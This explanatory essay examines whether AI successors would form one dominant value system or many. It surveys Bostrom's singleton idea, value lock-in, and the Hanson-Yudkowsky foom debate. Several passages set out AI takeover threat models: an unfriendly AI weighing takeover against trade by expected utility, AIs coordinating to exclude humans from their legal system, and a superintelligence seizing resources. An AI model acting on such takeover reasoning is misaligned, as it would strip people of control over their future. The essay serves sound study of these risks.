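# One Dominant AI Value System or Many Competing Ones

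## One power or many, and values that are fixed or still changing

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day hold most of the economic, military and cultural power that humans hold now. If they do, their values could be those of a single dominant power or of many rivals that keep opposing one another. A value system here means the goals and standards that an agent or institution uses to rank outcomes and decide what to do.

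The number of value systems matters because humans already leave the world to successors who disagree with them. Someone born in 1800 would find much of present-day morality strange or wicked, and people alive now have little reason to expect their distant descendants to share their views. Few regard this as a catastrophe, so a defender of AI succession can fairly ask why it would be worse for AI successors to hold different values. One possible answer is that human generations contain many value systems and none ever prevails permanently, whereas AI might bring a single one that does. That answer combines a prediction about how many powers and value systems there will be with a judgement about which outcomes people should accept, and evidence for the prediction doesn't support the judgement.

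AI values would also have a different origin. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that people have so far been unable to determine precisely what the next generation will value, or to build institutions that reliably carry out their goals after they die. AI developers at least try to choose their models' values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its AI model Claude to have, and compares clear rules with cultivating good judgement as ways to guide the model. Training may not instil those values, but developers can train many copies of a model on the same document, which parents cannot do with children.

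### What counts as a singleton

The usual word for a single dominant power in this debate is "singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

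Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) could also be a singleton, provided that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another example is a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.

Two further examples have no ruler. In the first, a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another spreads until everybody follows it. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check on one another well enough, joining is in the holdouts' own interest. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. In the second, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures independently come to accept basically the same values. Those values and everyone who holds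 them then make up an "agency" in his broad sense.

These cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race, where all sides would gain from restraint but none can rely on the others to show it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) again defines a singleton by its one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, then restates the definition as a regime that solves the major problems of global coordination or bargaining. He adds that the idea fits both a future that many human wills shape together and one that a narrow interest has captured.

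A singleton need not be one mind. In an early message about the concept, Bostrom (1998) wrote that it "does not imply a unity of mind" and leaves open which goals a singleton would pursue. One goal he mentioned was to let humans and their descendants pursue their own goals free from coercion. In the 2005 note, he compares the variety possible inside a singleton to that of a liberal democratic state. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security, and might increase the diversity within it if that served its goals.

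Because the term "singleton" is so broad, it can be unclear whether a world has one power or several. Suppose two great powers sign a treaty that covers every important dispute, and AI systems on both sides enforce it. If solving the major coordination problems is enough, this arrangement looks like a singleton. If there must also be a single agency at the highest level, the answer depends on whether the enforcement machinery amounts to one and can fend off threats to itself. An argument about singletons that applies only to a machine dictator leaves out most of what the term covers.

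### Several powers, and leads that could end their rivalry

A multipolar world is one with several top powers, none of which can dominate the rest. The term comes from international relations, where scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two, or more than two centres of power. The EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021), which explains these terms, also gives a looser usage in which any world with more than one centre is multipolar. Writers on AI mostly follow the looser usage, under which two rival AI powers would be enough. For example, Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, which summarises a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world.

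The number of top powers can differ from both the number of AI systems and the number of value systems. A million AI programs that all serve one government add up to one power, and rival powers can want the same kind of thing and fight over who gets it. Bostrom raises the possibility that many competing AIs could be copies or slight modifications of the same template, in which case they might disagree very little about what is good.

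A multipolar world could end if one actor pulled far enough ahead of the others. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes *Superintelligence*, which defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The size of the lead needed depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

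A decisive lead gives its holder the capacity to create a singleton, but the holder might decline to use it, and then no singleton forms. A singleton could also form without a decisive lead, for example if states of roughly equal strength agreed to create a world republic. The best-known proposed route to a decisive lead is "foom", a fast and local jump in one AI's ability as it improves itself, though a lead could also build up slowly.

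### Drift, contestation and lock-in

How many powers there are is one matter. Whether their values can still change is another, and it has its own vocabulary.

Value drift happens when the values of a person, a society or an AI change over time in a way that no one chose as a whole. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the invention of agriculture as an example. Farming led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchical political organisation, and this probably made people more accepting of hierarchy without anyone deciding that it should. This happened partly through selection pressure, since values that help their holders grow or win tend to become more common. Drift can also happen inside a single mind. The paper notes that human values seem to be spread across a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, so new experience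 can shift them, and that AI systems may turn out to be similar.

Contestation is the continuing ability of people or AI systems with different values to oppose, criticise and displace one another's values. It differs from drift, because a dictator's convictions may change over thirty years although nobody dares to argue, and two parties may argue for just as long without changing their views. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), contestation in a legal order requires open, public and neutral procedures through which the people affected can bring in what they know, challenge outcomes and demand reasons. An AI system that imposes the outcome it predicts to be best bypasses these procedures, even if its predictions are excellent. The paper adds that every objective function (the quantity that an AI system tries to maximise) favours some values over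 others, and so settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open.

The opposite extreme is global value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as a change after which all powerful actors hold values from "a much-reduced subset" of the many that powerful actors might have adopted before, and are very unlikely to adopt values from outside that subset. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also use the term for shorter cases that last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

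The definition refers to "all powerful actors", and the reduced subset may contain more than one value system, so global value lock-in does not require a singleton. If the subset shrank to a single value system that every power shared and acted on, the powers would count as a singleton under Bostrom's convergence example, but if several incompatible systems remained, there would be lock-in without a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues assume one dominant institution when they argue that very long-lasting lock-in is feasible, but they say that values might stabilise without one.

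The definition is also about what is likely rather than what is possible. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. MacAskill, who calls the newer definition the best he knows of, objects that emphasising impossibility leaves out rulers who could change their minds and alter society but never will. He regards such rulers as some of the central cases of lock-in.

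Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled views of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument. Because both count as lock-in, showing that a future is locked in does not show that it is bad.

### Four combinations

A world can have one top power or several, and its values can be fixed or open to change, which makes four combinations.

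| | Values fixed | Values open to change |
|---|---|---|
| **One top power** | A world dictatorship run by copies of the dictator | A democratic world republic |
| **Several top powers** | Rival powers that have each fixed their own values | Rival powers whose values keep changing |

MacAskill illustrates a dictatorship with fixed values by supposing that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI that closely imitated his personality. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Death would not have removed him, and none of his lieutenants would have had different ideas. If such a regime ruled the whole world, it would be a singleton whose values nobody could challenge. It might not even need much repression because, as MacAskill notes, the ruler could design a population that approved of the regime.

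A democratic world republic is just as dominant, but its citizens can vote to change what it does. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could probably prevent revolution while still letting its population change the system by voting. They suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution keeps its procedure for change fixed. When a state goes wrong today, rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours may inspire reform. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would have none of these checks, so a world republic that lost its internal openness would have no outside help in restoring it.

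Rival powers whose values keep changing are the familiar case, because states have been like this throughout recorded history. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. They also mention Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Soviet case looks something like learning from an example, while Japan acted out of fear. Openness of this sort ensures that values can change, but not that they change for good reasons. Bostrom describes an AI version in which many AIs with different goals compete for human customers and investors, and none can seize control alone or in a coalition. He doubts that this balance would last long without a state strong enough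 to enforce the law.

The last combination, in which rival powers have each fixed their values, is the easiest to overlook. MacAskill points out that countries could use AI to lock in their own institutions even if no country dominated the world. If defence were also much easier than attack, and stayed so, none of them could conquer the others. He suggests that whoever first settled a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely. Such a world could contain thousands of value systems, with none ever displacing another by persuasion or force.

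Both distinctions are matters of degree, and the two can affect each other. MacAskill expects a one-world government to be more persistent than a state with competitors, because it lacks competition, one of the pressures that historically forced states to change. So a singleton may well make fixed values more likely, but values could still change under a singleton or become fixed in a multipolar world.

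### The claim at issue

According to the objection to AI succession, human value change is tolerable because many value systems exist side by side and none of them is final. Replacing them with one AI value system would end that.

The first half of the claim is a judgement about human history, and it is open to dispute regardless of AI. In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the writer C. S. Lewis, who feared that some future generation would gain the power to decide the values of everyone after it. On Carlsmith's reading, Lewis thought that teaching the young differs from manipulating them because teacher and pupil both answer to the same objective morality. If Lewis was right, plurality was never what made it acceptable for one human generation to succeed another.

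Carlsmith also gives a reason to distinguish "plural" from "unfinished". Suppose that a highly inclusive, democratic and global process settled the values of the future within one generation. The choice would be plural, but it would be finished once made, and the participants would be a tiny number compared with the future agents who had to live with the result.

The second half of the claim, about what AI successors would be like, could be false in more than one way. There might be many AI value systems instead of one, or a single order whose members can still disagree and change its goals, as in the world republic. A critic of AI succession who relies on the claim therefore needs more than a forecast that one power will win, because that power might permit disagreement and change. A defender who replies that there will be many AIs also needs to show that they would differ in what they value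 and remain able to change one another's values.

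## The view that one AI system will prevail

Bostrom, who defined the singleton, also proposed the singleton hypothesis: that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He regards this as an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. The hypothesis covers every kind of singleton, including a world republic, so it is broader than the claim that one AI system will prevail. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known defence of that narrower claim, arguing in 2008 that a self-improving AI could overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours.

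### Bostrom's five grounds

Bostrom first points to history, in which people moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then added regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. But a trend towards bigger units doesn't necessarily lead to a single one. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. The last step may also be harder than the earlier ones, because tribes and cities often joined together against an outside enemy, and a union of the whole world would have no human enemy outside it.

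Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI might make a singleton easier to create. Bostrom adds that cryptography might make one harder to create, at least if it relied on strong central control, and he doesn't estimate which effect would be larger. Some of these technologies may have more effect on what kind of singleton forms than on whether one forms. For example, reliable lie detection would help a dictator find dissidents, but it would also help rival states trust a treaty.

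A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might also give one agency a decisive lead. That agency could then stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that its security depends on. This doesn't establish how likely anyone is to get such a lead.

People might also want a singleton to solve coordination problems such as arms races. A catastrophe could speed up this demand, and Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Those examples also show how weak the demand has been. After two wars that killed tens of millions of people, the great powers kept their own armies and gave themselves a veto in the United Nations. Founding a world authority is itself a coordination problem, because each state would like the authority to bind every state but itself. Bostrom allows that "enlightened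 resistance" could make a singleton less likely if creating one seemed to require too much sacrifice or risk.

His last reason is that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever if security technology let it prevent every internal challenge. Permanence matters because the hypothesis is only that a singleton will form eventually. Suppose, for illustration, that a singleton has a 1% chance of forming in any given century and that no singleton ever ends. After 100 centuries the chance that one exists is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and after 300 centuries about 95%. This calculation assumes that no other outcome is permanent. But rival powers might settle into a permanent stand-off, as in MacAskill's example of star systems that nobody can conquer, or everyone might die out first. If a permanent stand-off is as likely as a singleton in each century, the chance of a singleton never rises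 above about 50%.

Of these grounds, only the decisive lead would produce a singleton quickly and without broad agreement. It also concerns AI most directly.

### Improvement that feeds on itself

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about such a lead with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

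Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools, and then still better ones, all in private, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which spent the 1960s building computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later Engelbart had lost most of the funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

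Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, improving the design of the mind itself. Natural selection built the human brain, which then produced science and technology, but science has barely changed the brain's design. An AI could change its own design. Suppose its programmers ask it to find a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory uses the method it is trying to improve. If it succeeds, it can install the improvement in itself and think slightly better when it works on the next problem.

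Yudkowsky compared this with reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who earns $10 a year and spends it has received $20 after two years and $30 after three. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth. In symbols, y = mt turns into dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Computer chips had already improved exponentially with human researchers designing them. If the researchers themselves ran on the latest chips, he suggested, the naive equation would be dy/dt = e^y, which goes to infinity in finite time. He didn't expect a literal infinity, but he thought it would be very odd if the curve stayed the same.

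He also didn't think that anyone could use such equations to calculate what a real AI would do. He drew only the qualitative conclusion that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, just as the reaction in a nuclear pile dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Earlier programs had fizzled. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to push some later AI past the critical point. It could then add computing power by taking over poorly defended computers or renting more. It would also start with a great advantage in speed, because a processor of the time performed two billion steps a second while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times.

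Much depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Yudkowsky inferred from evolution that brain design had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and evolution didn't take vastly longer to produce it than to produce the brains before it. Hanson found this evidence far from sufficient.

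Hanson also objected to the equations. Growth usually involves dozens of factors, many of which speed one another up, yet total growth still tends to be exponential. An equation with only two factors that reinforce each other, and no diminishing returns, can produce an explosion. The disagreement is easier to see in a simple family of equations, dy/dt = y^a, where y is an AI's ability.

- If a = 1, ability grows exponentially.
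- If a = 2, doubling the AI's ability quadruples its rate of improvement, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time.
- If a = 1/2, doubling its ability raises the rate by only 41%, and ability grows roughly with the square of time.

All three have the feedback loop, so the loop alone doesn't settle the matter. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is roughly what the exponent a stands for.

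These equations also count against the idea that only a narrow "keyhole" lies between fizzling out and exploding, since every value of a between 0 and 1 gives growth that does neither. Yudkowsky had a better argument for the keyhole, based on processor speed. A two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Nothing about human life determines where in that range, or outside it, an AI's growth would fall, so to people it would probably look either almost motionless or terrifyingly fast.

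That works for thinking, but less well for anything an AI has to wait for. Hanson doubted that a week-old machine could secretly build an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky replied that it could order custom proteins online, with a 72-hour turnaround, and use them to start building molecular machines. Hanson said that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins.

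### Growth without precedent

Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. He estimated that ability, measured by something like economic output, would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. That is over sixty doublings, or one every two and a half hours. The world economy was then doubling about every sixteen years.

Hanson counted three sudden jumps in the growth rate in human history and thought another might come within a century, after which the economy could grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he expected the whole world to share in it, as had happened with farming and industry. He compared Yudkowsky's forecast to a start-up's sales chart that runs flat and then shoots upwards. Even if a founder showed that half of all possible models of demand lead to billions in profit, he argued, investors would be right to notice how few million-dollar investments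 have ever paid billions. Yudkowsky answered that no general law rules out such growth, since Microsoft and Google exist.

Yudkowsky also rejected the estimate of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He imagined that people would take some years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more after that. His precedents were the origins of life and human intelligence. Hanson asked why anyone should accept these as the right comparison.

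Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had spent decades testing on familiar cases. Yudkowsky answered that these cases fit more than one explanation. For example, progress in chips might depend on how much time passes, how much money is invested, or how fast researchers think. These explanations are hard to separate using the historical record because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed.

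Precedent is strong evidence against a one-week jump, since nothing people have built has grown nearly that fast. It is weaker evidence against a slower jump, and Yudkowsky maintained that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Whether two years is fast enough for one system to prevail depends on how far behind its rivals are.

### Why the improvement would stay in one place

An ordinary lead in AI development can become decisive if ability starts to double faster. Suppose two AI projects follow the same exponential path, one six months behind the other. The leader's ability is then 2^(L/d) times the follower's, where L is the lead and d is the time that ability takes to double. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as able. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as able, and if it doubles every day, the ratio has more than fifty digits.

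Hanson said the key issues came from a jump much shorter than teams' lead times and reaction times. If the jump took years, rivals could learn from the leader, and the AI's creators could slow it down near human level to examine its goals. He objected to the two-year version because, if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

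The calculation also assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader. Yudkowsky expected this for several reasons. One was that he doubted there would be a market of specialised AIs, each doing one human job well. He thought that doing biology research as humans do it, for instance, takes a whole mind, which could also learn many other jobs. He compared a market of specialised AIs to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

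Yudkowsky also thought that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two of them might each form a concept of the same apple, but the concepts would be, in effect, in different languages. In 2008, researchers could download example data, but they couldn't buy the concepts another program had learned and add them to their own programs. Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to share. General insights might be worth selling, but only to an AI clever enough to apply them to its own design, and he expected the jump to start before many AIs could do that.

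Hanson considered this a poor guide to a mature industry, because new technologies first appear in many forms and then converge on common standards, leaving people who stick with odd standards on the margins. Academic researchers neglect compatibility because they want to publish papers, whereas commercial developers try much harder to share. He argued that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead when design depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely to when information leaks and standards are shared. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

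He came to think the dispute depended on the roles of architecture and content. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones, including what it knows. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole sector can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from EURISKO and moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc, saying he would fear it no more than a dictionary program, even if it ran on a computer the size of the moon.

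Hanson then supposed that there were twenty deep insights into architecture, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so helped it find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had thrown the brain together haphazardly, and that correcting the visible flaws in how people do science would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect room for improvement, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the improvements quickly.

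Hanson seems to have been closer to right about content, since today's language models depend so heavily on learning from vast amounts of human writing. But a leader might still be able to keep its advantage, because a company can also keep data, trained models and computing power to itself.

### Total tech wars and three landscapes

Hanson had another reason to distrust talk of a single winner. In his post "Total Tech Wars", he pointed out that people can frame any new technology as a contest, since some gain more from it than others, and any contest as a total war. People in a total war believe that the other side will accept only complete victory and that one side's gain is the other's loss. They refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent and put everything into growing and fighting. Such a war, he wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". If one government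 decides that whoever first builds advanced AI will rule the rest, it will stop sharing and start racing, and its rivals will have good reason to do the same.

Hanson accepted that one group could become enormously rich and powerful through a well-timed breakthrough. But he argued that most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom use their gains to hurt others much. He also pointed to the many government projects that wasted money trying to win technological races. He thought that anyone who considered AI far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology should give an argument for it.

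Yudkowsky thought the phrase "total war" inflammatory and inaccurate, since one side can win everything without any fighting. He replied by distinguishing three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody ends up dominating, even if the participants keep their technology to themselves. In a steep one, one participant pulls ahead by compound growth if nobody shares, but the front-runner controls only a small part of the total progress if they do. In the third kind, there are upward cliffs, or progress is naturally hard to share. Participants may trade everything they know up to some date, and then one of them makes a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world. Or a participant may leave the arrangement and keep its own results secret while watching everyone else's published work.

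A belief in total war can be self-fulfilling only on the steep landscape, because that is the only one where the decision to share determines whether anyone dominates. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably had a steep landscape and that AI's had cliffs.

If he was right about AI, talking about cliffs doesn't create them, and Hanson's warning doesn't apply. But the three landscapes are only a classification. The case for putting AI in the third depends on the arguments about self-improvement and locality, which Hanson disputed. Governments also can't easily tell a steep slope from a cliff in advance. A government that mistakes a slope for a cliff will withhold its technology, and may help produce the single winner it feared. Hanson worried about AI projects for the same reason. Even if AIs can't easily take over, a project that announces a plan to have its AI do so could start a serious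 conflict.

A cliff needn't lead to takeover by one party. Yudkowsky mentioned binding agreements made beforehand, which the parties might enforce by examining one another's source code or by continuous monitoring. He also thought that a future without some global order would be abhorrent, but that judgement doesn't make a singleton any more likely.

### Ten for trading, a thousand for taking over

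Yudkowsky imagined an "unfriendly" AI, indifferent to human welfare, that had just gained a decisive first-mover advantage. It could share its technology and trade, which would be worth 10 units of utility to it, or take over the universe, which would be worth 1,000. He regarded it as a matter of simple decision theory that the AI would take over.

The comparison assumes that the takeover succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p and failure is worth nothing, its expected value is 1,000p, which is greater than 10 whenever p is above 1%. With these numbers, it would be rational to attempt a takeover with a 2% chance of success.

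The threshold rises a good deal if others can punish failure. Suppose the AI loses 100 units if its attempt fails. It then prefers takeover only if 1,000p − 100(1 − p) is greater than 10, which requires p to be above 10%. If it loses 1,000 units, p has to be above 50.5%.

It also changes if the AI values each additional unit of resources less than the last. Yudkowsky's figures are utilities, so they already include how much the AI values extra resources. The effect shows up only if 10 and 1,000 are treated as amounts of resources and converted to value by some rule. The table gives two such rules, along with the effect of a better offer from the AI's trading partners.

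| Assumption | Takeover is better if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Failure pays 0 | 1% |
| Failure costs 100 | 10% |
| Failure costs 1,000 | 50.5% |
| Value is the square root of resources, and failure leaves none | 10% |
| Value is the logarithm of (1 + resources), and failure leaves none | 35% |
| Trade is worth 500, and failure pays 0 | 50% |

An AI that can do everything it wants with 10 units of resources gains nothing from the other 990, so it has no reason to take any risk for them. For other AIs, these changes matter only when the AI could well fail. An AI at the top of a real cliff is almost certain to succeed, so its chance of success is above every threshold in the table. The payoff comparison is therefore convincing if there are cliffs, but much less convincing in the world Hanson expected, where many AIs have similar strength and institutions can punish an aggressor.

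Hanson also questioned whether competition would produce creatures willing to gamble on such terms. The researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts in the debate, had argued that lineages (an ancestor and all its descendants or copies) would come to value resources almost in proportion to their quantity. A 1% chance of winning the whole solar system would then be as good to them as splitting it equally with 99 others. Hanson replied that a lineage's long-run success is the product of its growth over many periods, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. A lineage that accepts a 1% risk of extinction in every period, in return for faster growth, has about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand periods. Selection therefore favours creatures that weigh each step by the logarithm of the result, and so avoid bets that could ruin them.

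Yudkowsky accepted this for long series of bets whose effects multiply. But he didn't accept that evolution would make creatures value the logarithm of their numbers for its own sake, because creatures with other final goals would place the same bets as a means to those goals. Shulman thought that a far-sighted agent would recognise a final conflict as an exception and change its behaviour at once. Hanson answered that the agent would have to be rather confident that the conflict was the last one. Hanson's argument applies to creatures with a long history of selection, which the first very powerful AI may not have.

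### What the winner would value

Yudkowsky's forecast covered values as well as power. In his default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that alters itself haphazardly, and its values may drift until it becomes able to guarantee its own improvements. At that point, he wrote, "its values freeze (forever)". He hoped instead for a "Friendly AI", which would also keep its goals through a billion changes to itself, but would get them from a procedure for working out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Hanson, by contrast, expected values to go on changing as they always had.

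Yudkowsky feared for humanity even if no single AI won. He thought that many AIs improving together and sharing everything would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson replied that AIs would rely on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would put those institutions at risk.

By 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that AI based on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had advanced earlier and faster than he had suggested in his debate with Hanson. He said an AI's abilities could jump just because developers used more computing power, without the AI rewriting its own code. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from AI of this kind. Engineers train such systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can tell from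 the numbers what goals the systems end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made this way would want things nobody intended, would have uses for the resources humans live on, and would win any conflict with humans. They claim to know the outcome but not the steps leading to it, much as one can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves.

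The restated case no longer depends on a small team having a few deep insights, or on a program rewriting itself in a week. A self-improving AI would make matters worse, but the conclusion doesn't require one. It also doesn't require a single victor, because humans would lose just as surely to several superintelligences that divided the world among themselves. Readers persuaded by the book have a strong reason to fear AI successors, but they would still need an argument about leads and locality to conclude that only one will prevail.

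## The view that AI successors will continue ordinary value change

Hanson doubts that one AI will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but he does expect AIs to dominate the economy eventually and to develop values that people today would find strange. He doesn't regard this as a special cause for alarm, because he expects much the same of human descendants. He set out the view most fully in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), after a series of conversations with people who held very different opinions about AI risk. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

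1. Human values have changed enormously over history, and they have also differed greatly between societies at any one time.
2. Competition, new technology and chance caused most of the change. Reflection and argument had only a modest influence.
3. Values would go on changing without AI, probably faster than before.
4. Companies will build AIs to fill roles that humans fill now, and law, property and competition will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Early AIs will therefore share many human values, which will then drift.
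5. AI successors with strange values would be one more case of descendants with strange values, so fear of them is largely fear of the future.

None of the premises implies that ordinary value change is acceptable, so a reader could accept them all and conclude that people should fear the human future more than they do.

### How much values have changed, and what changed them

The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased several of Hanson's conversations. In one, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked what ancient people would, on reflection, dislike about the modern world. Hanson answered that people no longer worship the old gods, respect their family lineage or defer to their elders. They talk back to authority, indulge themselves, have more sexual partners and care more about romance than devotion to family. Many ancients would also object to how modern people command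 and destroy nature.

The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that such changes might be superficial. People's ideas about how to live could have changed while a core value, such as experiencing happiness, stayed the same. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now. He also saw no principled way to identify the core. Someone might not mind losing a particular song as long as people still like hip hop, losing hip hop as long as people still like music, or even losing music as long as people enjoy something equally complex and skilful. Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value.

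How much values change depends on how broadly one describes them. Most wedding songs from 500 BC are gone, but people still have music at weddings. Hanson's claim holds for particular customs and beliefs, but it can be disputed for the broader values behind them.

Hanson attributes most of the change to selection between cultures, which spread their values by lasting longer, growing faster or attracting more imitators than others. As people have grown richer over the past few centuries, the pressure that led farming societies to favour hierarchy and obedience has eased, and he thinks people have partly gone back to the values of foragers. They accept rank and orders at work, but outside it they prefer travel, art, democracy and sexual freedom. He thinks argument seldom played much part in these changes, because people mostly adjust their attitudes to their circumstances.

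In a short post on the EA Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues from the same history that no generation gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or values drift substantially at random. A few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence, but nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, that slavery should become common or that disease should spread. He therefore finds it unclear what people mean when they warn that AI could make humanity lose control of its future.

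Garfinkel suggests three clearer worries. The first is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. His example is the humans in *The Matrix*, who may have about as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did, but far less over how they live. The second is that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. The third is that humanity might miss a rare chance to take control by coordinating well and then locking some things in. Missing that chance would be a loss only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than the default.

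All of this could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. Similarly, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, failed because of politics, not because of how engineers had designed the bomb.

Garfinkel's history supports Hanson's, except that he attributes the changes much more to technology and economic growth than to random drift. He guesses that without technology and growth, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as it did from the average society of 10,000 BC. But he is more worried than Hanson about AI. He thinks its results could be much worse by present standards than the results of farming were by the standards of hunter-gatherers, because human biology creates strong biases towards certain values and an AI needn't have them. Since past generations lacked control over how values changed,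 people may have no less freedom to choose the outcome than before, but the outcome could still be worse.

### A faster future, with or without AI

Hanson expects value change to speed up because economic growth has. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years as of 20,000 years ago, about every 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and roughly every 15 years now. As an illustration, if values changed by the same amount with each doubling, someone who lives for eighty years at today's rate would see about as much change as people saw in five thousand years when the economy doubled every thousand. If the economy doubled every year, the same lifetime would include eighty doublings instead of about five.

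Besides AI, Hanson mentions social media, mind-reading and genetic engineering as technologies that could contribute to this. He adds that later generations of humans could deceive their elders, rebel, and seize their property or even kill them. Without rebelling, they would still grow richer and more capable and take over the positions of power.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that he cared about the rate of change. If each generation differs from the last by 1%, people accept it, even though the differences add up to a very different future. An abrupt takeover leaves them much less chance to influence whatever replaces them. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responded to this kind of objection by asking why clock time should matter, rather than the rate at which the important creatures experience events.

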